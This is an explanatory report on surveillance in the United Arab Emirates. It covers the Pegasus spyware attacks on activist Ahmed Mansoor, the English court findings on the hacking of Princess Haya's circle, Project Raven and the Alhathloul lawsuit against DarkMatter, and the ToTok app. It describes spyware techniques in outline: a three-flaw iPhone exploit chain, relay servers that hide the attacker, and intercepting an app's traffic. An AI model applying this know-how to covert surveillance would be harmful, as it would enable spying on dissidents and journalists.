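# State surveillance technology in the United Arab Emirates: spyware, Project Raven, ToTok and AI policing

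## Commercial spyware and the case of Ahmed Mansoor

Since about 2011, researchers, journalists, prosecutors and one English judge have linked the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to several forms of secret or mass surveillance. The Emirati state or bodies close to it are said to have bought spyware from foreign companies, run a hacking unit that employed former US intelligence workers, and been behind the popular calling app ToTok. Abu Dhabi and Dubai also use software to analyse footage from large camera networks. The evidence is uneven. Some people have admitted their part, and laboratories and courts have established other facts, but much of the evidence is reporting that those involved deny.

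The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf, each with a hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest. Its ruler is the federal president, and its ruling family controls national security. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a son of the country's founder, is the national security adviser and chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence group. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is the federal prime minister. Dubai is not a sovereign state, which later mattered in an English court case.

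Public criticism of the government can lead to prison. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* describes a penal code and a cybercrime law so broadly worded that courts have jailed citizens and foreign residents over social media posts. A 2014 counterterrorism law lets the executive label people terrorists without involving a judge. Anyone who founds or runs a group the state considers terrorist can face life in prison or the death penalty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2025).

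The UAE also uses these powers against foreigners. In January 2025 Lebanon deported the Egyptian-Turkish poet Abdulrahman Youssef al-Qaradawi to the UAE over a post he made in Syria criticising the Emirati, Egyptian and Saudi governments. An Abu Dhabi court convicted him in August 2026 and the president pardoned him weeks later, according to Ata's *UAE President pardons Abdul Rahman Yusuf Al Qaradawi*. Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that a South Sudanese political commentator was still detained without charge a year after his arrest.

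### How the spyware works

Spyware is software secretly installed on a phone or computer to copy its data and monitor its user. Attackers usually install it by exploiting a flaw in the device's software. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so even a fully updated phone is vulnerable to it. An attack is called one-click if the owner has to tap a link, and zero-click if the owner does not have to do anything.

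Private companies sell spyware to governments, usually as "lawful intercept" products for police and intelligence work. One such product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group makes for spying on phones. Much of what outsiders knew about Pegasus in 2016 came from what appear to be NSO product documents, which leaked along with a competitor's emails. *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) draws on those documents. Its publisher, Citizen Lab, is a University of Toronto group that studies digital attacks on activists and journalists.

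According to the papers, when a target opens a Pegasus link, the phone connects to a relay server, which passes the request to a second server on the customer's premises. The second server checks the phone's model. If the customer has an attack that works on that model, the server sends it back through the relay. If not, or if the attack fails, the browser opens a harmless website and the owner notices nothing. Stolen data also returns through a chain of relays, so anyone who examines the phone finds the relays but not the government behind them. This is the main reason it is much easier to tell that an attack used Pegasus than to tell who ordered it.

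### The attacks on Mansoor, 2011 to 2016

Al-Monitor (2021) describes Ahmed Mansoor as an Emirati electrical engineer, poet and father of four. He was for years the country's best-known human rights campaigner. In March 2011 he received an email with an attachment that looked like a PDF of a pro-democracy petition he had signed, but was a program carrying spyware from FinFisher, a British-German company. Mansoor noticed the file type and did not open it. The next month the authorities jailed him and four other activists on charges of insulting the country's leaders. The five received a pardon in November. Afterwards officials took Mansoor's passport, someone stole his car, and $140,000 disappeared from his bank account.

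In July 2012, a malicious Word document used an old flaw in Microsoft Office to infect Mansoor's laptop with spyware from Hacking Team, an Italian company, and intruders broke into his email soon after. Citizen Lab traced the outgoing data to an Emirati intelligence agency that apparently operated under Sheikh Tahnoun's office. Of the attempts on Mansoor that Citizen Lab described in 2016, this one was the most directly traceable to the state. Later attempts, in 2013 and 2014, mostly used off-the-shelf remote-access tools and failed, though someone hacked his Twitter account.

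Between 2012 and 2016, an operator that Citizen Lab calls Stealth Falcon targeted other Emirati dissidents at home and abroad. It sent links through a fake URL shortener that profiled the visitor's computer, checked its antivirus programs and tried to unmask users of the anonymity network Tor. It also sent Word documents that installed custom spyware if the reader enabled macros. The UAE later arrested five of the targets or convicted them in their absence. Another target was Rori Donaghy, a journalist in Britain who had written about leaked emails involving members of the Emirati government. Citizen Lab concluded from what it called strong circumstantial evidence that Stealth Falcon was connected to an entity within that government.

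On 10 and 11 August 2016, Mansoor received two text messages that promised "new secrets" about torture in Emirati prisons. Each contained a link. He did not tap the links and forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, whose researchers recognised the web address from their list of suspected NSO servers.

The researchers reset an iPhone 5 to factory condition, with the same version of iOS as Mansoor's iPhone 6, and typed in the link by hand. The browser showed a blank page for about ten seconds and closed. Nothing more happened on the screen, but the researchers were recording the phone's internet traffic and saw it download the spyware.

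Three zero-day flaws made this possible. The first, in the Safari browser's engine, let the web page run the attacker's code. Because an iPhone isolates its browser from the rest of the system, the attack needed two more flaws to go further. The second revealed the memory location of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The third let the code corrupt the kernel and disable the rule that an iPhone runs only software with a valid signature. The phone then downloaded and installed the spyware, which would restart at every reboot and blocked Apple's automatic updates. Lookout, a mobile security company, examined the same material and reached the same conclusion. Neither team knew of an earlier case in which a remote attack had gained this level of access to a targeted user's iPhone.

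Citizen Lab reported the three vulnerabilities to Apple on 15 August. About ten days later, Apple released an update that fixed them all, and Citizen Lab published its findings at the same time.

The 2016 attack failed because Mansoor never tapped the link, so the spyware's capabilities are known only from the copy on the test phone. That copy could record ordinary, WhatsApp and Viber calls. It could also read text messages, Gmail and chats in more than a dozen apps, copy contacts, calendars and saved passwords, track the phone's location, and switch on the microphone and camera. End-to-end encryption does not protect against this spyware, because it runs on the phone where the owner reads the messages.

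### Who sent the messages

Citizen Lab made two claims about responsibility, and they are not equally strong.

Two pieces of evidence support the claim that the tool was NSO's Pegasus. The first is that the captured spyware contained hundreds of fragments of text with the name "Pegasus" in them. The second, which is much stronger because the text could have been planted, comes from the servers. Roughly a year before Mansoor received the messages, while tracking Stealth Falcon, the researchers had found an unfamiliar attack site, worked out how its server behaved and scanned the internet for similar servers. They found 237, including the server behind Mansoor's link and the two that received the spyware's data. Old scanning records then showed that at least 19 of the 237 had once answered visitors in an unusual way. In 2013 and 2014, 83 addresses had answered in the same way, and web domains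 registered to NSO had pointed to some of those 83.

Alastair Beresford, a Cambridge professor of computer security who had never worked on Pegasus before, later assessed this reasoning. The English High Court judgment *Re Al M (Fact-finding)* (McFarlane, 2021) records that he still had questions of detail but thought the method offered a way to show that the spyware meant for Mansoor came from NSO and was therefore likely to be Pegasus.

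The evidence that the UAE government was the customer is circumstantial, the word used in the University of Toronto's *Citizen Lab researchers discover attack on iPhone belonging to UAE activist*. NSO sells only to governments. Attacks of this kind are expensive (a dealer had paid a million dollars for a similar set of zero-days in November 2015), and the Emirati state had apparently targeted Mansoor before. One email address also linked a Stealth Falcon server to the fake news sites that first led the researchers to NSO's network.

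The servers were rented machines in commercial data centres and gave no indication of who operated them. The same network had also appeared in messages to a Mexican journalist and in a tweet about a Kenyan politician, so an address on it does not by itself point to Abu Dhabi. The 2016 evidence includes nothing comparable to the data trail of 2012. Some accounts are more certain than the evidence allows. Citizen Lab's director, Deibert, wrote in *Disarming a Cyber Mercenary, Patching Apple Zero Days* that Emirati security agencies would have controlled the phone, and Human Rights Watch (2025) attributes a spyware attack on Mansoor to the Emirati government without qualification. The word "likely", used in Citizen Lab's own report, fits the evidence better, although it is hard to name another government that would spend so much to read one Emirati activist's phone.

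Citizen Lab's report includes no reply from NSO or the UAE. NSO stated its general position in a December 2020 letter to the English court, saying that it licenses its technology only to government intelligence and law enforcement bodies, for use against serious crime and terrorism, and does not condone other uses. It refuses to name its customers. In the same proceedings, the ruler of Dubai maintained that he could neither confirm nor deny that the UAE had ever had a contract for Pegasus.

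### What the English High Court found

Those proceedings were between Sheikh Mohammed and his former wife, Princess Haya bint Al Hussein, over their children. She had left Dubai for England in April 2019. On 5 August 2020 her solicitor, Fiona Shackleton, received two separate warnings that someone might be spying on her phone. One began with Bill Marczak, who co-wrote the 2016 Citizen Lab report. He had been monitoring the phones of an activist known to the court as Mr X and noticed Shackleton's law firm among the addresses in contact with the same Pegasus servers. The other came from NSO through Cherie Blair, a barrister who advised the company.

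In a judgment on 5 May 2021, Sir Andrew McFarlane, the senior family judge in England and Wales, found that Pegasus had been used to hack the phones of the princess, Shackleton and a second solicitor, and that the phones of three of the princess's staff had at least been targeted in the same operation. About 265 megabytes of data, equivalent to some 500 photographs, had left the princess's phone, but nobody could establish what the data was.

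Marczak told the court that he had "high confidence" that Pegasus was on the phones and "medium confidence" that the UAE government was responsible, meaning that other governments remained plausible. Unlike a laboratory, which picks its own cases and sets its own scale of certainty, McFarlane had to decide whether each allegation was more likely true than not, with the burden of proof on the princess. He heard both sides, and the ruler's barrister cross-examined Marczak for more than six hours. McFarlane treated Marczak as a witness with an interest in the outcome and took seriously the risk of confirmation bias. Beresford, the independent expert, at first found no trace of surveillance. He confirmed most of the analysis once he had Marczak's methods, though he still relied on Marczak to collect some of the data.

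McFarlane gave no weight to Marczak's opinion on who was responsible and relied instead on non-technical evidence. NSO sold only to sovereign states, so the customer could not be Dubai but could be the UAE, whose head of government was the ruler of Dubai. No one else had a comparable interest in what the princess was telling her lawyers, and the court had already found in 2019 that the ruler had used the power of the state against members of his family. NSO had also investigated and cut off the customer concerned, at a cost McFarlane put in the tens of millions of dollars. He concluded that agents of the ruler, of Dubai or of the UAE had probably carried out the surveillance, with the ruler's express or implied authority.

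The finding has legal force but does not amount to near-certainty. McFarlane remarked that the ruler's alternative suggestions, which eventually settled on Jordan, might have had "some traction" under the criminal standard of proof, though the ruler offered no evidence for them. The Court of Appeal (2021) refused his appeal in August. DW's *UK court rules Dubai ruler hacked ex-wife's phone* (2021) reported that when the judgments became public in October, he denied the allegations and said that "these matters concern State security".

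Marczak told the court that the operator behind the messages to Mansoor had also targeted Mr X in 2015. McFarlane accepted that a single state had used Pegasus on Mr X and on the princess's circle in 2020, but made no finding about who sent Mansoor the messages in 2016. The court did conclude that, four years after the attempt on Mansoor, Pegasus was probably in use on behalf of a senior Emirati leader against people who were neither criminals nor terrorists.

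### Trials and imprisonment

Security forces raided Mansoor's home just before midnight on 20 March 2017, seven months after the failed attack, and he has been in prison since. In May 2018 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced him to ten years in prison, a fine of one million dirhams (about $272,000) and three years of surveillance. PEN International's *Ahmed MANSOOR* lists the offences as insulting the "status and prestige of the UAE" and publishing false reports on social media to damage its relations with its neighbours. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the sentence in December 2018.

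According to Human Rights Watch, the charges were based partly on emails and WhatsApp messages that Mansoor had exchanged with foreign human rights organisations. It is not publicly known how prosecutors obtained them. The spyware attack of August 2016 failed, so it cannot have been the source. The 2012 infection could have exposed older emails, but the authorities could also have found them by searching his devices after his arrest. Because the trial was closed and the authorities have refused to release the charge sheet or the ruling, there is no way to tell whether spyware helped to convict him.

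A second case followed while he was serving that sentence. In December 2023 prosecutors charged at least 84 people, many of them already in prison, with founding and running a secret terrorist organisation, the Justice and Dignity Committee. Human Rights Watch describes the committee as an independent advocacy group formed in 2010, and the defendants' activity as peaceful. In July 2024 a court convicted 53 of them and sentenced Mansoor to another 15 years. The Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 4 March 2025 after a single hearing that none of the prisoners attended. The state news agency's report, published by Emirates 24/7 as *Federal Supreme Court rejects appeals in 'Terrorist Justice and Dignity Organisation' case*, uses the government's name for the group. ICTJ's *UAE Supreme Court Upholds Sentences Issued in Mass Trial of Dissidents* (2025) noted that the agency gave no reasons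 for the decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court convicted 24 more defendants whose cases a lower court had dismissed and sentenced them all to life, bringing the number of life sentences in the case to 67.

In November 2026 Mansoor was still in prison, serving sentences totalling 25 years. PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor* cites reports that he is held in an isolation ward at Al-Sadr prison in Abu Dhabi, in a cell without a bed, drinking water or a shower. It adds that the prison has repeatedly refused him family visits. These details are hard to verify. Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2025 that he had gone without a bed or mattress "until recently", which suggests some improvement. In June 2025 a relative of one of the mass-trial prisoners said the prisoners had apparently left solitary confinement, but stressed that nobody could confirm it. The Emirati authorities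 deny mistreating Mansoor and do not let independent observers visit him.

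## Project Raven and the lawsuit against DarkMatter

In Mansoor's case the UAE probably bought finished spyware from NSO. It also had its own hacking programme, Project Raven, which employed former US intelligence workers. Three of its senior staff, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, admitted in 2021 that they had conspired to break US computer-crime law. The agreement they signed names no victims, but Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, has been trying since December 2021 to show in a US court that she was one.

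Alhathloul's lawsuit has made much of the programme's history public. The fullest account is in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* by Karin Immergut (2025), the federal judge hearing the case in Oregon. Immergut was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so she assumed that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true, as US judges do at this stage. She did not decide whether anyone hacked Alhathloul's phone. She also drew on the three men's admissions, sworn testimony and a December 2019 Reuters investigation. She assumed for the time being that the Reuters findings were true, but would not treat them as established because the defendants probably dispute them.

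### From CyberPoint to DarkMatter

According to Alhathloul's complaint, the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Maryland cybersecurity company, in about 2009 to build a surveillance programme. CyberPoint recruited Americans from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and from other US intelligence agencies. Its staff needed US government licences for the work, which allowed CyberPoint to help the UAE defend against cyberattacks but not to hack anyone. Adams worked there as a senior software engineer from 2010, Baier led Project Raven from 2012, and Gericke was a project leader in 2013.

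Between December 2015 and February 2016 the UAE moved the programme to DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and all three men went to work there. As a foreign company, DarkMatter was not directly subject to the same US laws as CyberPoint, their previous employer. Alhathloul alleges that under DarkMatter the programme hacked the phones of people the UAE and Saudi Arabia saw as dissidents.

The offensive work appears to have begun before the programme moved to DarkMatter. The men admitted to crimes during their time at both companies, and Alhathloul's complaint says the targeting of dissidents continued under DarkMatter. The men also remained subject to US law after the move. All three were US citizens when they joined DarkMatter, although Gericke ceased to be one in February 2017.

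DarkMatter employed the three men but, according to the testimony, lent them to a UAE government unit called Cyber Intelligence Operations. They kept their DarkMatter email addresses and benefits and stayed in the same building as other DarkMatter employees. This arrangement, known as secondment, is now central to the company's defence because it lets DarkMatter argue that the government was responsible for any hacking.

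### Karma and the 2021 agreement

The programme's best-known tool was Karma, a zero-click system for breaking into iPhones through iMessage. Alhathloul alleges that Karma installed software that copied data from the phone, including its location and the contents of apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook.

Karma relied on exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. According to the complaint, Baier bought two of them from US companies on DarkMatter's behalf, and DarkMatter paid into the sellers' US bank accounts. An Apple update in September 2016 made the first less effective, and Baier acquired the second about a month later. The complaint also alleges that the defendants hid the origin of their attacks by routing them through servers and anonymity services in the United States. In its formal answer to the complaint, DarkMatter Group (2025) denies that it bought the exploits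 or hacked anyone.

The three men, by contrast, signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice in September 2021, under which prosecutors hold back charges while the accused admit facts and meet conditions. They admitted that they had knowingly and wilfully conspired to violate several laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. They also admitted to exporting hacking tools without the US government's permission, Courthouse News reported. They accepted, in a statement of facts attached to the agreement, that their systems had given the Emirati unit unauthorised access to computers and phones around the world, including computers and servers in the United States. Immergut cites another passage as an admission that they used Karma to hack people in the United States.

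These admissions are the strongest evidence about Project Raven, because the men made them to prosecutors and against their own interest. But they bind only the men, since DarkMatter did not sign the agreement. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company just refers the court to the agreement's text.

### What Alhathloul says happened to her

Alhathloul campaigned under her own name against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving and its male guardianship system. In 2016 she organised a petition asking King Salman to end guardianship. According to the complaint, Saudi officials tried to block her website and called her campaign "an existential threat to Saudi society".

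In late 2017 she was living and studying in Abu Dhabi. On 17 November the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington announced on Twitter that she would speak at its conference on women in the Gulf. She arrived in the United States on 28 November, tweeted that she was there, and spoke on 30 November, criticising the Saudi government's treatment of women. She left on 2 December. She says that throughout the trip she had her iPhone with her and used it to write to other activists, and Project Raven was copying its contents.

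On 13 March 2018 Emirati security officers arrested her in Abu Dhabi, took her to an airport within hours and sent her to Saudi Arabia, according to *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*, a case summary by the Center for Justice and Accountability, one of the groups representing her. She alleges that in May Saudi authorities moved her to a secret prison, where interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private communications. Saudi prosecutors later tried her alongside other women activists, and the charging document referred to her contacts with human rights groups abroad, including some in the United States. She has since left prison, but a travel ban kept her in Saudi Arabia as of August 2025.

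Alhathloul learned of the alleged hacking from Reuters in late 2019. According to Immergut's summary of the reporting, Reuters interviewed former Project Raven workers and reviewed the programme's documents. It found that the programme had used Karma in 2016 and 2017 to take photos, emails, text messages and locations from the iPhones of "hundreds of activists", and had targeted her in 2017 under the code name "Purple Sword".

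Reuters' reporting is the main evidence connecting Project Raven to her phone in particular. Her complaint alleges the hack "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client infers but did not witness, and Immergut mentions no technical examination that found traces of Karma on the phone. Reuters' sources could identify the operators, but the public has no copy of the code. In Mansoor's case, the code is known but the sender is inferred.

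The interrogators' knowledge of her messages suggests surveillance, but it does not prove that Karma was the source. They could have learned about the messages by searching her phone after her arrest or from the people she wrote to. The charging document also mentions material found on her social media account.

### Why the first lawsuit failed

Alhathloul sued DarkMatter and the three men on 9 December 2021. She accused all of them of computer fraud and of conspiring with Emirati officials to commit it. She also accused the men of helping the UAE persecute her, which she called a crime against humanity.

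Immergut dismissed the case on 16 March 2023 without ruling on any of this, because she found that the court lacked personal jurisdiction, or power over the defendants. A US court has that power over outsiders only if they deliberately directed their conduct at the United States, the claim arises from that conduct, and it is reasonable to make them defend the case there.

Courthouse News reported that the case failed on all three points. Alhathloul's main link to the United States was that the attack had passed through Apple's servers there, and Immergut held that this did not amount to targeting the country. The harm to Alhathloul's phone had occurred abroad, and the defendants had significantly altered the US technology before using it against her. But Immergut thought more facts might fix these problems and let her try again.

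The amended complaint of May 2023 described the trip to the United States for the first time and gave details of the exploit purchases. Immergut then allowed limited questioning of the defendants about their US dealings and any data taken from the phone during the trip.

The law changed while the judge was considering the new motions to dismiss. On 21 April 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Oregon, ruled in *Briskin v. Shopify*. It allowed a California shopper to sue a Canadian e-commerce company for placing tracking cookies on his device during a purchase. The court held that a company aims its conduct at a place when its contacts there are its own choice and not an accident. The plaintiff no longer has to show that the company singled that place out for special treatment.

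### The ruling of August 2025

Immergut first issued her new decision on 28 July 2025, and the court unsealed a version dated 12 August. She allowed the computer-fraud and conspiracy claims to proceed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also represents Alhathloul, said this was the furthest any human rights case of its kind had gone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

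The defendants mainly argued that any hack took place in the Gulf, that Alhathloul then chose to carry her phone to the United States, and that they did nothing to it there. Immergut answered that taking data from a phone is itself unlawful, and that doing so while knowing the phone was in the United States amounted to targeting the country. She inferred their knowledge from the publicity around the trip, the alleged constant tracking of the phone's location, and how soon the arrest followed. She put that interval at less than three months, though by her own dates it was slightly more. The alleged tracking is much the strongest of these reasons, since anyone following the phone's location would have seen it arrive in Washington.

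The men also testified that the Emirati unit had a policy of not targeting devices in the United States. Gericke said the policy forbade staff to break into, or copy data from, any device they had determined was there. Immergut gave this testimony little weight because the defendants produced no document showing that the policy existed. If it did exist, she added, they must have been checking where devices were, which supported the claim that they knew where Alhathloul was. Baier had also admitted at least one "inadvertent collection" from a device in the United States, and the 2021 agreement contradicted the claim that the unit had avoided US targets.

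Some of this reasoning depends on the early stage of the case, when Immergut had to resolve factual disputes in Alhathloul's favour. Staff could have collected data once by accident while mostly following a real policy. If they checked locations and obeyed the rule, they would have stopped copying her data when she landed. At trial, she would have to show that they probably did not follow the rule.

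All three men said they did not recognise Alhathloul's name or her alleged code names. Immergut found their testimony inconsistent. Baier had overseen the unit's operations and knew of some targets, but could not recall any by name. Adams said he knew targets by name but did not know whether anyone needed a name to target a person. Immergut deferred the question of whether the men had targeted Alhathloul until both sides have had a chance to gather evidence on it.

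She rejected the remaining defences to the computer-fraud claims more briefly.

| Defence | Immergut's reply |
|---|---|
| The three men's conduct does not count against DarkMatter. | They were senior executives, so their dealings with the United States count as the company's for the purposes of jurisdiction. |
| If DarkMatter bought technology for the UAE, it did not know what it was for. | That may affect whether DarkMatter is liable, but not whether it dealt with US companies. |
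| US hacking law does not cover foreign conduct or a foreign phone. | Congress wrote the law to cover computers abroad that affect US commerce or communication. Alhathloul used her phone in the United States and to contact people there. |
| The complaint does not plausibly connect the defendants to a hack. | A plaintiff may rely on inference when the other side holds the facts. DarkMatter says that almost none of its records still exist. |
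| Alhathloul has not shown the $5,000 loss that the law requires. | She says she spent at least 100 hours dealing with the hack, which is enough at this stage. |
| A US court may not declare the official acts of a foreign state invalid. | The court has to decide whether the defendants broke US law, and can do that without ruling on the validity of any Emirati act. |

Immergut dismissed the persecution claim against the men and did not let Alhathloul amend it. Alhathloul had brought the claim under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. Under Supreme Court precedent, judges must refuse to allow a new kind of claim under the statute if there is even one sound reason to think that Congress might not want the remedy. Immergut assumed for the sake of argument that torture and arbitrary detention violate international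 law and that the men had helped cause them. But allowing the claim would in effect mean finding that the UAE, a key US ally, was committing crimes against humanity, and she thought that Congress and the president should decide whether to take that foreign-policy risk.

### DarkMatter's answer and the attempt to appeal

On 18 August 2025 the defendants asked Immergut for permission to appeal before a final judgment. DarkMatter Group's *Defendants' Joint Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), which the three men joined, focuses on Alhathloul's travel. Shopify allegedly knew that the shopper was in California around the time it installed its cookies, whereas the software was already on Alhathloul's phone when she travelled. The defendants say that she accuses them only of failing to switch it off then.

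A dissenting judge in the Shopify case had warned of a "traveling cookie" rule, under which a company could be sued wherever a customer happened to take a device. Immergut answered that the defendants had kept control over whether the phone sent data to their server. The defendants fairly objected that ordinary websites have the same control over their cookies. Her stronger argument is that they knew where Alhathloul was and continued anyway, but the defendants argue that even knowledge is not enough if the plaintiff chose to make the trip. The Ninth Circuit has not settled this question.

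Alhathloul opposed the request on 30 September, in a filing that EFF has published. The next day, DarkMatter filed its answer to the complaint. The company admitted that it employed the three men and that Baier held supervisory posts from about January 2016 to about November 2019. It said it knew too little to respond to the allegations about CyberPoint or about Alhathloul's arrest and torture, and therefore denied them. It also said that it lent staff to the UAE government as a contractor, and that it neither knew of nor took part in government operations involving her.

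DarkMatter also claims immunity on the ground that it acted as an agent of the UAE. This does not contradict its denial of involvement, because defendants may plead alternative defenses. But the claim puts the company on record as saying it worked for the Emirati state, a link that outside researchers usually have to infer.

Neither a decision on the early appeal nor a trial date appears to have been reported. Other spyware suits suggest that Alhathloul's case may depend heavily on the few days she spent in the United States. In 2022 a federal court in Florida dismissed DarkMatter from another hacking case, in which the plaintiff had not claimed that she or her phone was there at the time. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists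 targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). The journalists had relied on the attackers' use of computer infrastructure in California, much as Alhathloul relied on Apple's servers in her first complaint. Their lawyers said in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they intend to appeal. The appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, so that court may have to consider when foreign victims of spyware can sue in the United States even before Alhathloul's case reaches it.

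## ToTok and the companies behind it

In December 2019, The New York Times reported that the Emirati government was watching people through ToTok, a free calling app they had installed themselves. The reported surveillance covered far more people than Project Raven, which broke into phones selected by its staff.

### The block on internet calls

The UAE's Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (TRA) requires companies to get permission to offer voice calls over the internet. Etisalat and du, the country's two phone companies, block services that lack it. In 2019 they blocked calls on WhatsApp, Skype and FaceTime. This affected many residents, since most are foreigners with families abroad. They could subscribe to the licensed apps Botim or C'Me for 50 dirhams (about $14) a month, according to Oxford Business Group, but the person they called needed the same app.

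The block protects the phone companies' income from calls. It may also have a security purpose, since the law firm DLA Piper notes that the regulator has objected to services that were not open to lawful interception. WhatsApp is one such service because it uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices at each end can decode a call or message.

ToTok appeared in 2019 as a free app whose internet calls worked in the UAE. Its co-founder Giacomo Ziani told Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, that it had reached two million downloads in less than two months. He partly credited luck, because the UAE was revising its policy on internet calls before the Expo 2020 world fair. Gulf Business reported that in early December, Botim users received a message saying the company had agreed to provide services under the ToTok brand.

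Other companies also had the regulator's approval, so ToTok's approval does not show that the state ran it. But WhatsApp never received that approval. When the pandemic led the regulator to allow Zoom and Skype for Business in March 2020, it still excluded WhatsApp and the ordinary version of Skype, according to Analysys Mason's *COVID-19*. Gray (2026) reports in *How to Unblock WhatsApp Calling in Dubai and UAE in 2026* that WhatsApp calls were still blocked in June 2026.

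### The accusation

The Times reported on 22 December 2019 that the government used ToTok to follow the conversations, locations, images and other data of the people who installed it. Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019) cites US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and the newspaper's own investigation as the basis for this.

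The officials were in a position to know, but the assessment is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether US agencies saw Emirati officials reading ToTok data or inferred it from who owned the app. The rest of the evidence, from the app's code and company records, is public and easier to judge.

### What the app did

Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work for the US National Security Agency, examined the iPhone version of ToTok after the Times asked for help (*Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business*, 2019). He was able to read what the app sent by installing it on an iPhone from which he had removed Apple's restrictions, routing its internet traffic through his own computer, and switching off the check that would have made the app reject the rerouted connection.

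ToTok asked for access to the microphone, camera, photos, contacts, calendar and location. It gave an everyday reason for each, such as calendar reminders or the local weather, and users could refuse.

If the user allowed access to contacts, the app tried to upload the entire address book to ToTok's server. The upload had fields for names, phone numbers, email addresses, employers, job titles, birthdays and notes. Many messaging apps use contacts to find a user's friends, but that requires only phone numbers. If the user shared their location, the app sent exact coordinates to an outside weather service, although a forecast needs only the name of a town. Wardle's traffic records do not show whether anyone else received the coordinates.

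Much of ToTok's code came from YeeCall, a Chinese calling app. YeeCall's name appeared throughout the program, and ToTok's server returned the address of a YeeCall test machine. Wardle thought the publisher might have licensed or commissioned the code to get a working product quickly. The code's Chinese origin is therefore weak evidence of who could read the data.

Wardle found no malware, no backdoor and no attempt to exploit a flaw in the phone. This rules out Pegasus-type spyware in what he examined, but it is little evidence against the Times's account. An ordinary calling app and one run for an intelligence service would both request microphone access, look up the user's friends and pass messages through a server. They would differ in what happened to the data afterwards, which nobody can see from the phone.

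Examining the app on a phone still left Wardle with many open questions. He called his work a triage because the app was larger than 25 megabytes and he had little time. He saw that ToTok encrypted a picture before uploading it, but did not know whether it used end-to-end encryption. Without end-to-end encryption, the company could have read messages on its server, and even with it, the company could have recorded who contacted whom. ToTok's privacy policy promised that it stored data in encrypted form so that "local ToTok engineers" and intruders could not access it. This would not keep out a government that had the company's help.

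Address books are valuable to an intelligence service because they also describe people who never installed the app. For example, three hypothetical users, Amal, Ben and Chitra, upload their contacts. Dina has never used ToTok, but Amal has saved her number under "Dina, lawyer". Ben's entry includes her full name, employer and work email address, and Chitra's includes her birthday and a note that she is Sami's sister. A computer that groups entries by phone number can combine these into a short file on Dina, including the names of her brother and three people who know her.

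This does not take many users. Suppose 30 people have Dina's number and each has a 10 percent chance of uploading their contacts, regardless of what the others do. The chance that none of them uploads her number is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent, so Dina has about a 96 percent chance of ending up in the database. Real friends influence one another's choice of apps, so this figure is only a rough guide.

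Wardle suggested that a government could use such data to pick out people of interest and attack their phones with more expensive tools. It would make sense to combine ToTok with a programme like Project Raven in this way, but he gave no example of anyone being targeted like this.

### The denials and the app stores

Ziani told Khaleej Times that the accusation was a "complete fabrication" and spoke of a conspiracy against the UAE. In a video on 27 December, reported by Input, he appealed to the heads of Apple and Google and said that the founders had no links to any government. *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* (Gambrell, 2020) reports that he also denied collecting data from conversations and said ToTok needed the same access as other common apps. Wardle's findings broadly support his claim about access but can neither confirm nor refute his denial about conversation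 data.

The founders also cited Wardle in their defence. Their statement, carried by Gulf Business, quoted him as concluding that ToTok "simply does what it claims to do, and really nothing more", with no exploits, backdoors or malware. Wardle did write those words, but the part about exploits and backdoors comes from a sentence in which he called the app's ordinary behaviour the "genius" of the surveillance operation, if the claims about it were true. He complained to the podcast Malicious Life that the founders had taken him out of context and that this made them look "even more guilty". Quoting him out of context damages their credibility, but it is not evidence of spying. Wardle's remark about surveillance started from the Times's claims, so it does not independently confirm them.

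The regulator also denied any breach of privacy. It said that Emirati law prohibits "unlawful interception" and that ToTok, like other certified apps, had to meet strict standards, according to *UAE telecoms regulator responds to ToTok app issue*. The statement does not specify what interception the law allows.

Google removed ToTok from its store on 19 December 2019 and Apple did so the next day, after the Times had asked questions but before it published its story. When the story broke, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2019) only that the company takes action if it finds behaviour that breaks its policies. Google let the app back in on 3 January 2020. IT Security Guru's *ToTok has Returned to Google Play Despite Claims being a ‘Spy Tool’* (2020) also reported the return. The app disappeared from Google's store again on 15 February.

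### Who owned ToTok

The Times concluded that Breej Holding, the publisher named in Apple's store, was most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter, according to Middle East Eye's *Popular new chat app, ToTok, revealed to be UAE spy tool*. Bill Marczak, the Citizen Lab researcher who later testified in the English case, then traced the ownership in more detail and published the results in January 2020 as *A Breej Too Far*. He explained his method to Malicious Life.

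Marczak began with the store listings. Breej had an Arabic-sounding name, but ToTok's address on Google Play was in Singapore. He found Breej in the company register of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a business zone with its own commercial rules. The register listed a Hassan Al Rumaithi as director. The date of birth in Al Rumaithi's voter record matched that of a martial arts fighter with the same name, whom news reports described as Sheikh Tahnoun's adopted son. The shared name and birth date make a mistake unlikely, but they are weaker evidence than a document naming Tahnoun as the owner.

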